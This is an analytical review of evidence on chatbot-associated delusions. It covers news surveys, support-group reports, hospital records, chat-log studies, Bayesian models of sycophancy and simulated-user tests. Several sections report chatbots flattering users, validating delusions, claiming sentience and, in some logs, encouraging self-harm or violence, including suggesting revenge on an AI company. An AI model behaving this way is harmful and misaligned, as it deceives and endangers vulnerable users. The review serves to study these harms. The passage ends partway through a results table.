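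The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, yet all 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. Chung and colleagues attribute this to intensified media attention. The search method may also have contributed, since newspapers had been reporting such deaths since March 2023 and the top 100 results may favour recent stories. Chung and colleagues are mostly careful about causation, but a study of press coverage cannot establish their conclusion that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" in high-risk people.

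### Reports to the Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project, a support group, in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. He put a form online and looked for similar stories on Reddit. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he recalls messaging about 25 people in the first week and getting around ten replies, six of which involved deaths or hospital stays. Because he had sought out people who were already posting about a crisis, that alarming proportion can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

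*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a mathematical paper, cites the group's project as having "documented almost 300 cases". The cases are accounts that people submitted about themselves or their relatives, so "documented" overstates the evidence.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues examined such reports. The project gave them 237 anonymised responses from August 2025 to February 2026, and 185 remained after they removed duplicates, empty forms and responses with too little detail. Users wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Brisson is a co-author, though researchers at King's College London did the coding independently. Two authors receive research funding from OpenAI for other work.

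The raters judged delusions clearly present in 102 reports, of which 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones. Morrin and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery might explain why grandiose beliefs were more common. Another possible explanation is that people who fear surveillance are reluctant to describe that fear on an online form. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

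The raters found that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions. Most of the other 52 probably didn't describe the chatbot's replies clearly enough to judge. Across all 185 reports, the raters found only three in which a chatbot challenged the user's beliefs.

#### How far the raters agreed

Two clinicians rated each report, and Morrin settled their disagreements. On whether delusions were present, they gave the same rating 70.8% of the time, so they differed on about 54 reports. They would have agreed on some reports by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

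kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa for delusions was 0.52, which implies that the raters would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Morrin and colleagues call this moderate, and suggest that brief accounts often leave out how firmly a person held a belief. Other raters could easily have arrived at a figure somewhat higher or lower than 102.

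The raters agreed less on whether the person was having a first mental illness (kappa 0.35), which they coded as present in 83 reports. That count bears most directly on whether chatbots make healthy people ill, but it has low reliability. The raters agreed perfectly on which reports described a suicide death (kappa 1.00), but nobody verified the deaths.

#### Users and relatives told different stories

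| Feature coded as present | Users' own reports (95) | Reports by others (90) | Direct question on the form for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Yes |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Yes |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | A box to tick |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | No |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | No |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% | No |
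| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | No |

Some of these gaps are expected. People with delusions don't usually recognise them as delusions, and relatives who notice someone withdrawing may never see what the chatbot wrote. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may report the more severe or conspicuous cases.

But the questions on the form also affected the results. Relatives had to answer whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, so isolation unsurprisingly appears in most of their reports. Their form had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the paper's overall figure of 32.4% with previous mental illness is probably too low, and the 54.7% among users who reported for themselves is a better guide to this group. The relatives' form also had a question on "the type of harm caused", with boxes for psychosis, delusions and divorce, so anyone filling it in had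 already accepted that the chatbot did some harm.

The self-reports exclude people who died and tend to exclude people who still believe their delusions. James, a New York man who gave only his middle name, spent $900 on equipment to try to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. According to Michigan Public, he recognised his delusion only when he read a newspaper story about another user, so before then he would have had no reason to report harm.

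#### Why so many began in mid-2025

Only 86 reports gave a date for the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that the clustering may simply reflect growing use. They also point out that in April ChatGPT gained memory across conversations and OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

Publicity rose at almost the same time. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. *Support Group Launches for People Suffering "AI Psychosis"* (Harrison Dupré) describes members of the support group linking many cases to late April and early May, when the memory feature expanded. People who joined such discussions before filling in the form might have dated their own troubles to match.

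The collection period alone could produce a cluster. The form data begin in August 2025, when a crisis from that spring would have been fresher in people's minds than one from 2023. They end in February 2026, before many people whose troubles began that winter had recovered enough to write. Brisson said in a 2026 story by the news agency AFP, carried by Daily Sabah, that new cases were still emerging despite OpenAI's changes. The apparent fall after September may therefore be partly a delay in reporting.

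Chat logs could help separate these explanations because their dates don't depend on memory. If the GPT-4o update was responsible, the cluster should appear among people using that model and be much weaker among users of other chatbots. Morrin and colleagues had few cases for that comparison, because 126 of the 185 reports involved ChatGPT and only 86 gave dates.

### Notes from psychiatric services

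Staff write patient records during care, for purposes other than studying chatbots, so the records are less affected by people volunteering stories they have already connected to chatbots. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, searched the notes of all 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each supplied by ChatGPT.

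Of 10.7 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients matched the search. Two of the researchers read these independently, resolved their differences by discussion, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 using them for practical tasks.

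The researchers set a low threshold for harm. They included any chatbot use that potentially contributed to symptoms, with examples ranging from stimulating mania to excessive attention to calories. They also included patients whose delusions featured a chatbot or who had asked one about suicide. Some of these patients might have used a search engine in much the same way.

Dividing 38 by 126 gives 30%, but this is not the share of psychiatric patients using chatbots who are harmed by them, because the 126 are only the patients whose chatbot use someone recorded. A nurse is more likely to record that a patient thinks ChatGPT is sending him messages than that he used it to plan dinner. The share would have to be calculated from all users, including the unrecorded ones, most of whom probably came to no harm.

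Dividing by all 53,974 patients gives 0.07%, or about one in 1,420, but this is not the risk either, because the denominator includes people who never used a chatbot. The numerator omits patients whose harm staff missed, since nobody questioned patients systematically, and it includes people who might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 of these patients used chatbots. If chatbots harmed 400 of them and staff noticed only 38, the risk among users was 2%. If staff noticed every case but the chatbot made a difference in only ten of the 38, the risk was 0.05%. The study's figures are consistent with both risks, although the first is forty times the second.

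The number of matching notes rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase in notes describing possible harm. He also calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg", and many more may have gone unnoticed. Finding them would not show how many cases the chatbots caused, and Østergaard accepts that the study does not establish a causal link.

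#### A newer search in Tennessee

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, give more detail on the Vanderbilt records. They included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and found 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. In another 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes did not document any chatbot use. A keyword search picks up both groups, so a match does not by itself show that a patient used a chatbot. AI can enter a delusion much as radio and television did.

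The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened. In three, they classed it as a catalyst, meaning that it brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. In six, AI had become the focus of the delusion. No one has clinically validated these categories, but they suggest that most of these patients were already unwell before the chatbot had any effect.

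Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 who used chatbots in neutral ways. But 24 of the 28 had previously had outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, so a first episode of psychosis was not necessarily a first mental illness.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712 in the records. The Danish figure for delusions alone is 0.02% (11 of 53,974). The two rates are close despite the different countries, dates and definitions, but both depend on staff hearing about the chatbot and writing it down. They may be close partly because staff in both places seldom ask about chatbots.

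### How much their agreement adds

Cases of delusions during chatbot use appear in newspaper reports, a support group and the patient records of two hospital systems. Publicity may have contributed to all of these collections, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Publicity can increase the number of reports even when exposure stays the same. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found that the national database received an average of six reports of adverse reactions a month before any coverage, and 79 a month during four months of television stories the following year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a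 month to 24. The researchers attribute the increase to patients expecting side effects and then noticing or feeling them, though some patients may just have learned that they could report. Drug-safety researchers call publicity-driven reporting notoriety bias (*Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*).

The collections of chatbot cases are directly linked. James found the Human Line Project through a newspaper, and the project's moderators introduced members to journalists and researchers. The man whose story James had read helped found the group and later sued OpenAI, so the same person could appear in a news review, a support-group dataset and a court file. Hospital records may also overlap with the news. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York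 Times report in which a Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients whose delusions had escalated. Some of them may be among the 28 that Bergson and colleagues found.

The Danish notes are the best evidence that publicity alone does not explain the cases. They end on 12 June 2025, about eight weeks before the first of the Human Line responses that Morrin and colleagues analysed and three months before the earliest of the 71 articles, so later coverage cannot have influenced them. Earlier coverage might have, and so might Østergaard's 2023 warning, since he works at the university hospital in the same region. But publicity seems more likely to make a nurse write down a patient's chatbot use than to make her record a delusion the patient didn't have.

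The agreement among these sources makes it hard to dismiss chatbot-associated delusions as a media invention and gives reasonable grounds for investigating them. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause them. Someone who turned to a chatbot because she was already ill could appear in a newspaper, on Brisson's form or in a Danish record just as easily as someone whom the chatbot made ill.

The typical harms differ between collections. Suicide features in 57% of the coded news articles but about 2% of the Human Line reports. Minors are the subject of 30% of the articles and 7% of the reports. These differences probably reflect who is included in each collection more than what chatbots do.

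The collections also don't establish how common the problem is. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but the wave never came. At the rate in the Vanderbilt records, a clinic with 2,000 patients would most likely have recorded no cases in more than three years. Even if the rate among Torous's patients were ten times higher, a clinic of that size would have seen only two or three people with the problem in that time.

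## Chat logs of people who were harmed

In about half of the Human Line reports that described delusions, it was unclear whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. A chat log can usually show whether it did and, as in Ms. A's case, who introduced an idea. Lawyers use logs as evidence for the same reasons.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user asked for mind-blowing insights into reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that the two then developed together. Another showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. A third invented a ritual greeting to check that the chatbot was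 still the same one.

An exported log is still an incomplete record of what the user saw. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever the user edits a message or asks for a different answer. The researchers followed one branch of each tree and left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, that can affect the replies. They had no message times for eight participants, so those logs cannot show what time of day the participants were typing.

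### How a language model labelled 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026, and received more logs through the Human Line Project and journalists. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 remaining logs therefore contain delusions because they were selected that way. Most of the messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o. Its maker, OpenAI, supported the research with a gift and computing credits.

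After reading samples of the logs, the researchers settled on 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing a wish to die or claiming to be sentient. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so they used a Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model scored how well a code fitted each message from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

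They then checked 560 messages by hand, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message. The model agreed with the human majority (kappa 0.57) nearly as well as the people agreed with each other (kappa 0.61). But its errors were mostly in applying codes too often. Among 280 messages picked at random, the model applied the code being checked to 49 and the human majority to only 25.

Many of the percentages in the study are therefore probably too high, by an amount that varies by code. People agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it had marked as chatbot claims of sentience, eight of the 12 it had marked as delusional thinking by the user, and only four of the 13 it had marked as the chatbot giving the user or their ideas grand significance.

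### Delusions, flattery and claims of feeling

An average of 15.5% of each participant's messages endorsed a delusion, which the researchers defined as apparently sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Averaging by participant prevents one person, who contributed 31% of all the messages, from dominating the result. The chatbots' messages endorsed delusions nearly twice as often, at 29.4%. The researchers had no official diagnoses to compare with the labels on participants' messages.

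Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. This figure includes any claim to have emotions or intentions, so "I love you" counts as well as "I'm self-aware". More than 80% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way according to the paper's introduction, and more than 70% according to its chart. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy that includes restating the user's point and praising an idea, whether or not it deserved praise.

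Conversations tended to go on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. The paper's conclusion says that such themes "promoted" very long conversations, but its abstract more carefully allows that long conversations might also lead to the themes. Someone who wants a romance with a chatbot will probably both bring up love and stay longer. The 7.4 figure compares romantic exchanges with all others, including those of users who mostly discussed physics, so part of it reflects only that romantic messages come in clusters.

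### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, because these messages were so sensitive. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. Only three participants sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent that many of the violent ones, so the results describe a few people's crises. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

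| What the chatbot did within the next three messages | After suicidal messages (69) | After violent messages (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The rows overlap because a chatbot can both acknowledge a feeling and discourage acting on it. In one place the paper gives 17% for encouraging violence, but that seems to be the figure for discouraging it.

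The bottom row represents about seven suicidal messages and fewer than 30 violent ones. Some of these may share a reply, because the three-message windows overlap when someone sends several such messages close together. The language model also labeled the replies, and in the hand-checked sample, people upheld only three of the ten messages it had marked as facilitating violence and three of the ten it had marked as facilitating self-harm. Its labels may be more accurate right after an explicit threat, but the one-in-three figure for violence is unreliable.

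Some replies are clearly dangerous from the log alone, whatever effect they had on the user. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him.

### Modelling influence in both directions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the order of messages to estimate how much users and chatbots influenced each other. Its 390,447 messages from 19 users are essentially the same logs, so its results are a further analysis, not an independent replication.

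They reduced each message to a 1 if it endorsed a delusion and a 0 if it didn't. Their model predicts each message from the earlier ones along four paths. Influence can run from chatbot to human (CH), from human to chatbot (HC), from the human to their own later messages (HH), or from the chatbot to its own later messages (CC). For a user's message number t, the equation is:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α_H + β_CH × z_CH(t) + β_HH × z_HH(t)

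The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The term α_H reflects how often this user endorses delusions when nothing delusional has come before. Each z is a running total of earlier delusional messages on one path, and each β measures how strongly that total affects the next message. A matching equation for the chatbot uses α_C, β_HC and β_CC. The α and β values can differ between participants. The running totals fade as the conversation goes on:

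z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t−1) + u(t)]

Here u(t) is the number of new delusional messages on that path since the last step, and λ is the rate at which influence fades. The influence falls by half after ln 2 / λ messages, counting only messages from the side that receives it. All totals reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

Suppose Ruth is an average participant, and neither she nor the chatbot has yet written anything delusional. With the estimated averages (α_H = −2.98, β_CH = 1.25, λ_CH = 0.86), her next message has about a 5% chance of endorsing a delusion. If the chatbot now tells her that the repeated digits are a code, z_CH becomes e^(−0.86), or 0.42. That adds 1.25 × 0.42 = 0.53 to the log-odds and raises the chance to about 8%. If neither endorses the idea again, the chance falls to 6% for her following message. One delusional message from Ruth raises the chance of a delusional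 reply from the chatbot from 7% to 21%, and the chance falls to 9% for the reply after that.

| Path | Half-life (messages) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) | Messages over which high influence tended to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 0.38 | 9 |
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 | 4 |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 | 10 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 | 17 |

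The half-life measures how quickly the effect of a single message fades. The durations in the last column are longer because new delusional messages keep adding to the total effect. Users had a stronger but shorter-lived effect on the chatbot than it had on them. Even so, a chatbot's message had lost more than half of its effect by the user's next message.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences on average, plausibly because each reply draws on the chatbot's earlier claims. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

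To test whether the chatbot affected users at all, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user path and refitted the model. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, fell from −128,699 to −130,193. Twice that drop is 2,988. If the path were irrelevant and the rest of the model were right, this figure would exceed 7.8 only about one time in 20 when the path's three parameters were removed.

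The chatbot's messages clearly help to predict the user's, but only slightly for each message. Across about 181,000 user messages, including the path from the chatbot's messages to the user's raised the probability that the model gave to what the user actually did by less than 1% on average, partly because most messages are easy to predict anyway. With so many messages, even a small average improvement adds up to very strong statistical evidence.

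### Predicting a message and changing it

One series of events "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past can do. A falling barometer helps predict rain in this sense, but holding the needle still would not prevent the rain. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their result is of this kind and that an unmeasured factor could produce it. For example, if a user is losing sleep as the night goes on, tiredness may make both their messages and the chatbot's replies stranger.

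Labelling errors can also make it look as if a chatbot's reply led to a belief the user already held. Suppose Ruth already believes in the code but writes only, "What about the fourth invoice?" The labelling model gives that message a 0. The chatbot infers her meaning from earlier messages and explains the hidden warning, which gets a 1. Ruth then states her belief openly, which also gets a 1. The labels show her becoming delusional after the chatbot's reply, although her belief never changed. This could happen often, because the labelling model missed about a fifth of the delusional user messages that people identified in the hand-checked sample, and Mehta and colleagues' statistical model treats the labels as error-free.

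What one side writes can also affect how the other side's messages are labelled. The labelling model reads the three previous messages for context, so it might mark a user's "Yes, exactly" as delusional only because of the chatbot message just before it. The two labels would then be correlated even if the chatbot had not persuaded the user of anything.

Other simplifications could hide real influence. Because the totals reset with each new conversation, the model leaves out ChatGPT's memory and any conviction Ruth carries over from Monday to Thursday. It also counts only endorsements of delusions, so it cannot show whether corrections helped.

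Establishing causation requires knowing what Ruth would have written after a different reply. Researchers can rerun the chatbot's half of a conversation, but not hers. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) replaced one message from a simulated user with a calmer version and got a less worrying reply, and *DelusionEval* (2026) replays real transcripts from 18 users to other models. Mehta and colleagues consider a direct experiment unethical because it would mean trying to bring on long delusional episodes.

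Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, quotes Jared Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals. The chat logs show this encouragement, but they do not show whether it played a role in the illness.

### The missing comparison group

Everyone in these two studies was harmed, by their own account or their family's. The studies did not include similar users who stayed well, so they can't show whether the harmed users received unusual replies. If GPT-4o flattered everyone in more than 70% of its messages, that figure does not help explain why these 19 people became deluded. Moore and colleagues accept that their codes also fit ordinary conversations and should not be used to identify delusional ones.

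The number of messages can also overstate the evidence. Two participants wrote or received nearly half of the 391,562 messages, and messages within one conversation resemble each other. Both teams allow for differences between people in their main statistical models, but ten thousand more messages from the same person would add little evidence about anyone else. Interviews don't solve this problem either. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who reported such spirals, and Moore and colleagues say the accounts match the logs. But many of the same people are in both studies, so the match confirms what happened to them without adding a comparison.

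A matched comparison of logs would be more informative. Researchers could ask every patient with a first episode of delusions at several hospitals for their chat logs, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. They would match each patient who had used a chatbot with a user who stayed well and was similar in age, psychiatric history, sleep pattern and recent stress. Both should have used the same version of the same chatbot and voiced a similar strange idea, such as Ruth's about the invoices. Raters who didn't know which of the two fell ill would then judge how the chatbot answered when the idea first came up.

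Matching users on total hours of use would be a poor choice, because a chatbot's flattering answers may have kept someone typing. It would be safer to match them on their use before the strange idea appeared.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 200 such pairs. In 110 of them, both people received the same kind of answer, so those pairs don't affect the estimate. In 60, only the person who fell ill received an answer that validated the idea, and in 30, only the person who stayed well did. The odds ratio is 60/30 = 2, which for a rare illness means roughly double the risk after a validating answer. If the split were 45 and 45, validating answers would be equally common in both groups, and the comparison would provide no evidence that they contribute to the illness.

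Even a ratio of 2 could mislead, because users influence the answers they get. The UCSF patient told ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy", and someone who is already convinced may phrase a question in a way that invites agreement. Researchers could reduce this problem by using differences that users did not choose. For example, they could compare people who expressed similar ideas shortly before and shortly after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. They could also compare people who wrote nearly the same thing but got different answers, which sometimes happens because chatbots' wording is partly random.

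López González reports that UCSF and Stanford planned a study for 2026 that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This should help establish whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first. The study would not by itself provide the healthy user in each pair, since everyone in it would be a patient.

Companies hold the chat logs of both users who were harmed and users who were not, and some have published counts of worrying conversations. But they rarely know who later fell ill, while hospitals, which do know, seldom see the logs. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including records of worrying use that led to no reported harm, which a matched comparison would need.

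## Mathematical models and tests with simulated users

Researchers cannot rerun Ruth's half of a conversation, but they can replace her with a mathematical model or a simulated user. Some have written equations for how a reasonable person would react to a flattering chatbot, and others have sent chatbots messages from invented patients and graded the replies. These studies involve no real users, so they cannot show that a chatbot harmed anyone. They do let researchers change the chatbot's behaviour and keep everything else the same.

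### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that the digits on her invoices are a coded warning. She tells the chatbot, and it agrees. How far this should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that reply if the code is real divided by the probability of getting it if there is no code. If she assumes the chatbot would agree 60% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies her odds by that ratio after each agreeing reply:

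odds after n replies = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

Her belief starts at 10%, which is odds of 0.11. After five agreeing replies it is 46%. After ten it is about 87%, or odds of 6.4, and after 17 it is more than 99%.

Ruth's arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. If it agrees with whatever she suggests, it is as likely to agree when there is no code as when there is one. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, and ten replies should leave her confidence that there is a code at 10%. If she knew that half the replies were automatic agreement and the other half depended on the truth, the ratio would be 0.8/0.7, and ten replies would raise her confidence to about 30%.

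*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* turns this idea into a simulated conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts undecided, at 50%. In each round she voices an opinion, which the program picks at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. It reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

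The rate of sycophancy, π, is the probability that the chatbot's reply is selected to please the user. The chatbot then reports whichever of its two facts best supports the opinion she has just voiced, or makes something up if neither does. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

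With no sycophancy (π = 0), users almost never become sure of the false answer. A user would have to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, and the chance of that is below 0.8%, calculated from the paper's settings. At π = 0.1 the rate is significantly higher, though still below 3.4% by the same calculation. At π = 1, half the users become sure of the false answer and half become just as sure of the true one, because the chatbot amplifies whichever opinion the user first leans toward.

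The result at π = 0.1 is hardly a spiral in the ordinary sense. Even a user who was certain of the falsehood would see support for it in only 46% of replies, so the replies would still tend to weaken her belief. A false belief can sustain itself in this model only if π exceeds about 0.17. The paper cites a 2025 estimate of 0.5–0.7 for leading models of the time.

#### True facts and forewarned users

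The researchers then tried two remedies. They stopped the chatbot from inventing anything, and made the user aware that the chatbot might be flattering her. An aware user does not know π, but she estimates it from the replies as she goes.

| Chatbot | User | Where false certainty was significantly more common than at π = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Unaware | At every π from 0.1 up |
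| Reports only true facts | Unaware | From 0.1 up, but at lower rates |
| May invent evidence | Aware | From 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Reports only true facts | Aware | From 0.2 up |

A truthful chatbot can mislead a user by choosing which truths to report. In each round it has two facts to choose from, each with a 40% chance of being misleading, so at least one is misleading in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). In those rounds, a fully sycophantic chatbot can, without lying, support a user who is sure of the falsehood. It could do this to Ruth by telling her about real codes hidden in real documents and never mentioning how often digits repeat by chance.

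Awareness lowered the rate of spirals at every π. It worked best against extreme flattery, which an aware user soon notices and learns to ignore. But aware users were more vulnerable to the truthful flatterer than to the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that carefully selected facts are harder to detect as flattery than invented ones.

Another simulated chatbot invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled unaware users too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot did at every π above zero, so inaccuracy alone does not explain the result.

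### Which assumptions carry the result

The word "cause" in the paper's title is accurate for the simulated users, because the rate of spirals changed when the researchers changed π. Whether the word is also accurate for people depends on how closely they resemble the model.

The simulated user treats every reply as new evidence, but a careful person would count ten replies about the same three invoices as closer to one piece of evidence repeated ten times. The simulated user also has no other source of information. If Ruth showed the invoices to a colleague who was ten times as likely to shrug if there was no code as if there was one, a single shrug would cancel out nearly six agreeing replies.

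A simulated user who thought the suspicion had a 10% chance of being true would voice it only about one time in ten, so the flattering chatbot would mostly tell her that the digits meant nothing. To hear ten agreeing replies in a row, Ruth would have to keep raising her suspicion while mostly disbelieving it. Frightened people may well do that, but the model does not include this behaviour. The researchers report that users who start out leaning towards the truth spiral less often, although the pattern across conditions stays the same.

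The model offers an explanation of how someone could reach a confident false belief. Its biggest gap is that it does not account for the persistence that the word "delusional" implies. An ideal Bayesian always changes her mind when she meets enough contrary evidence, so the model does not explain why someone would keep the belief after her sister had gone through the invoices with her.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also models the user as a Bayesian and finds that confirming evidence raises her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth. The researchers then tested this prediction on people in a rule-discovery task. Both analyses assume a rational user who takes replies at face value, so their agreement adds only a little evidence. But both undermine the argument that only a foolish or already ill person could be misled by a chatbot's agreement.

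### Inventing a patient and grading the replies

Researchers assume a rate of sycophancy when they model a conversation mathematically. To find out how real chatbots behave, they write messages that a deluded or distressed person might send, enter them into a chatbot, and grade the replies. The graders may be clinicians, trained students or another language model working from written criteria.

The first tests with simulated users appeared in 2025. *The Psychogenic Machine* put eight models through 16 scripted scenarios of 12 turns each, and scored how far the replies confirmed a delusion, enabled harm and directed the user to help. Spiral-Bench, described in *AI Induced Psychosis*, had a language model play an overeager "seeker" who eventually rants about delusional beliefs. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, but later researchers still use the three scores from *The Psychogenic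 Machine*.

In the simplest design, researchers send a chatbot one message and grade its one reply. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of this kind in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages showing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiosity, and paired each with a control message of similar length and style but no psychotic content. They sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT, which gave 474 pairs of message and reply. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced a reply rated it as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate.

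The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high after a psychotic message as after its control for the free version, and about eight times as high for the paid version of GPT-5. Dolan's headline gives the first figure as "26 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 5% of control messages got a poor reply, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that 58% of psychotic messages did, about 12 times the control rate.

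The controls rule out the possibility that ChatGPT gives poor answers to everyone. But the ratings were not fully blind, because a clinician reading a message about implanted thoughts knows it is not a control. Ordinary messages are also much easier to answer appropriately. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, thinks the study may understate the problem because it tested single messages, while the reported cases involved very long conversations.

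Longer tests need a source for the user's messages, and each option has a drawback. Giving every model the same script makes the results easy to compare, but the scripted messages don't respond to what the chatbot writes. A language model playing the user can react to each reply, but then each chatbot faces a different conversation, and the simulated user may not behave like a patient. Replaying transcripts from real users keeps their words authentic, although they were answering a different chatbot.

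Grading is also difficult because clinicians disagree considerably about which replies are worrying. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual exchanges were. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other's and 0.49 with a language model's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model is therefore about as good a judge as one more clinician.

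### What a long history does to the next reply

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested whether the earlier conversation changes how a model responds. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. By the end, Lee was convinced that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious.

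The researchers then tested five models with none of this conversation, with its first 50 turns and with all of it, presenting the chatbot's turns as the model's own. Each model then received a test message, such as one in which Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. The models answered 12 messages at all three lengths and four more after the full conversation, giving 200 replies in total. Human coders, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored 195 of the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion. They also scored safe behaviour, such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help.

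| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
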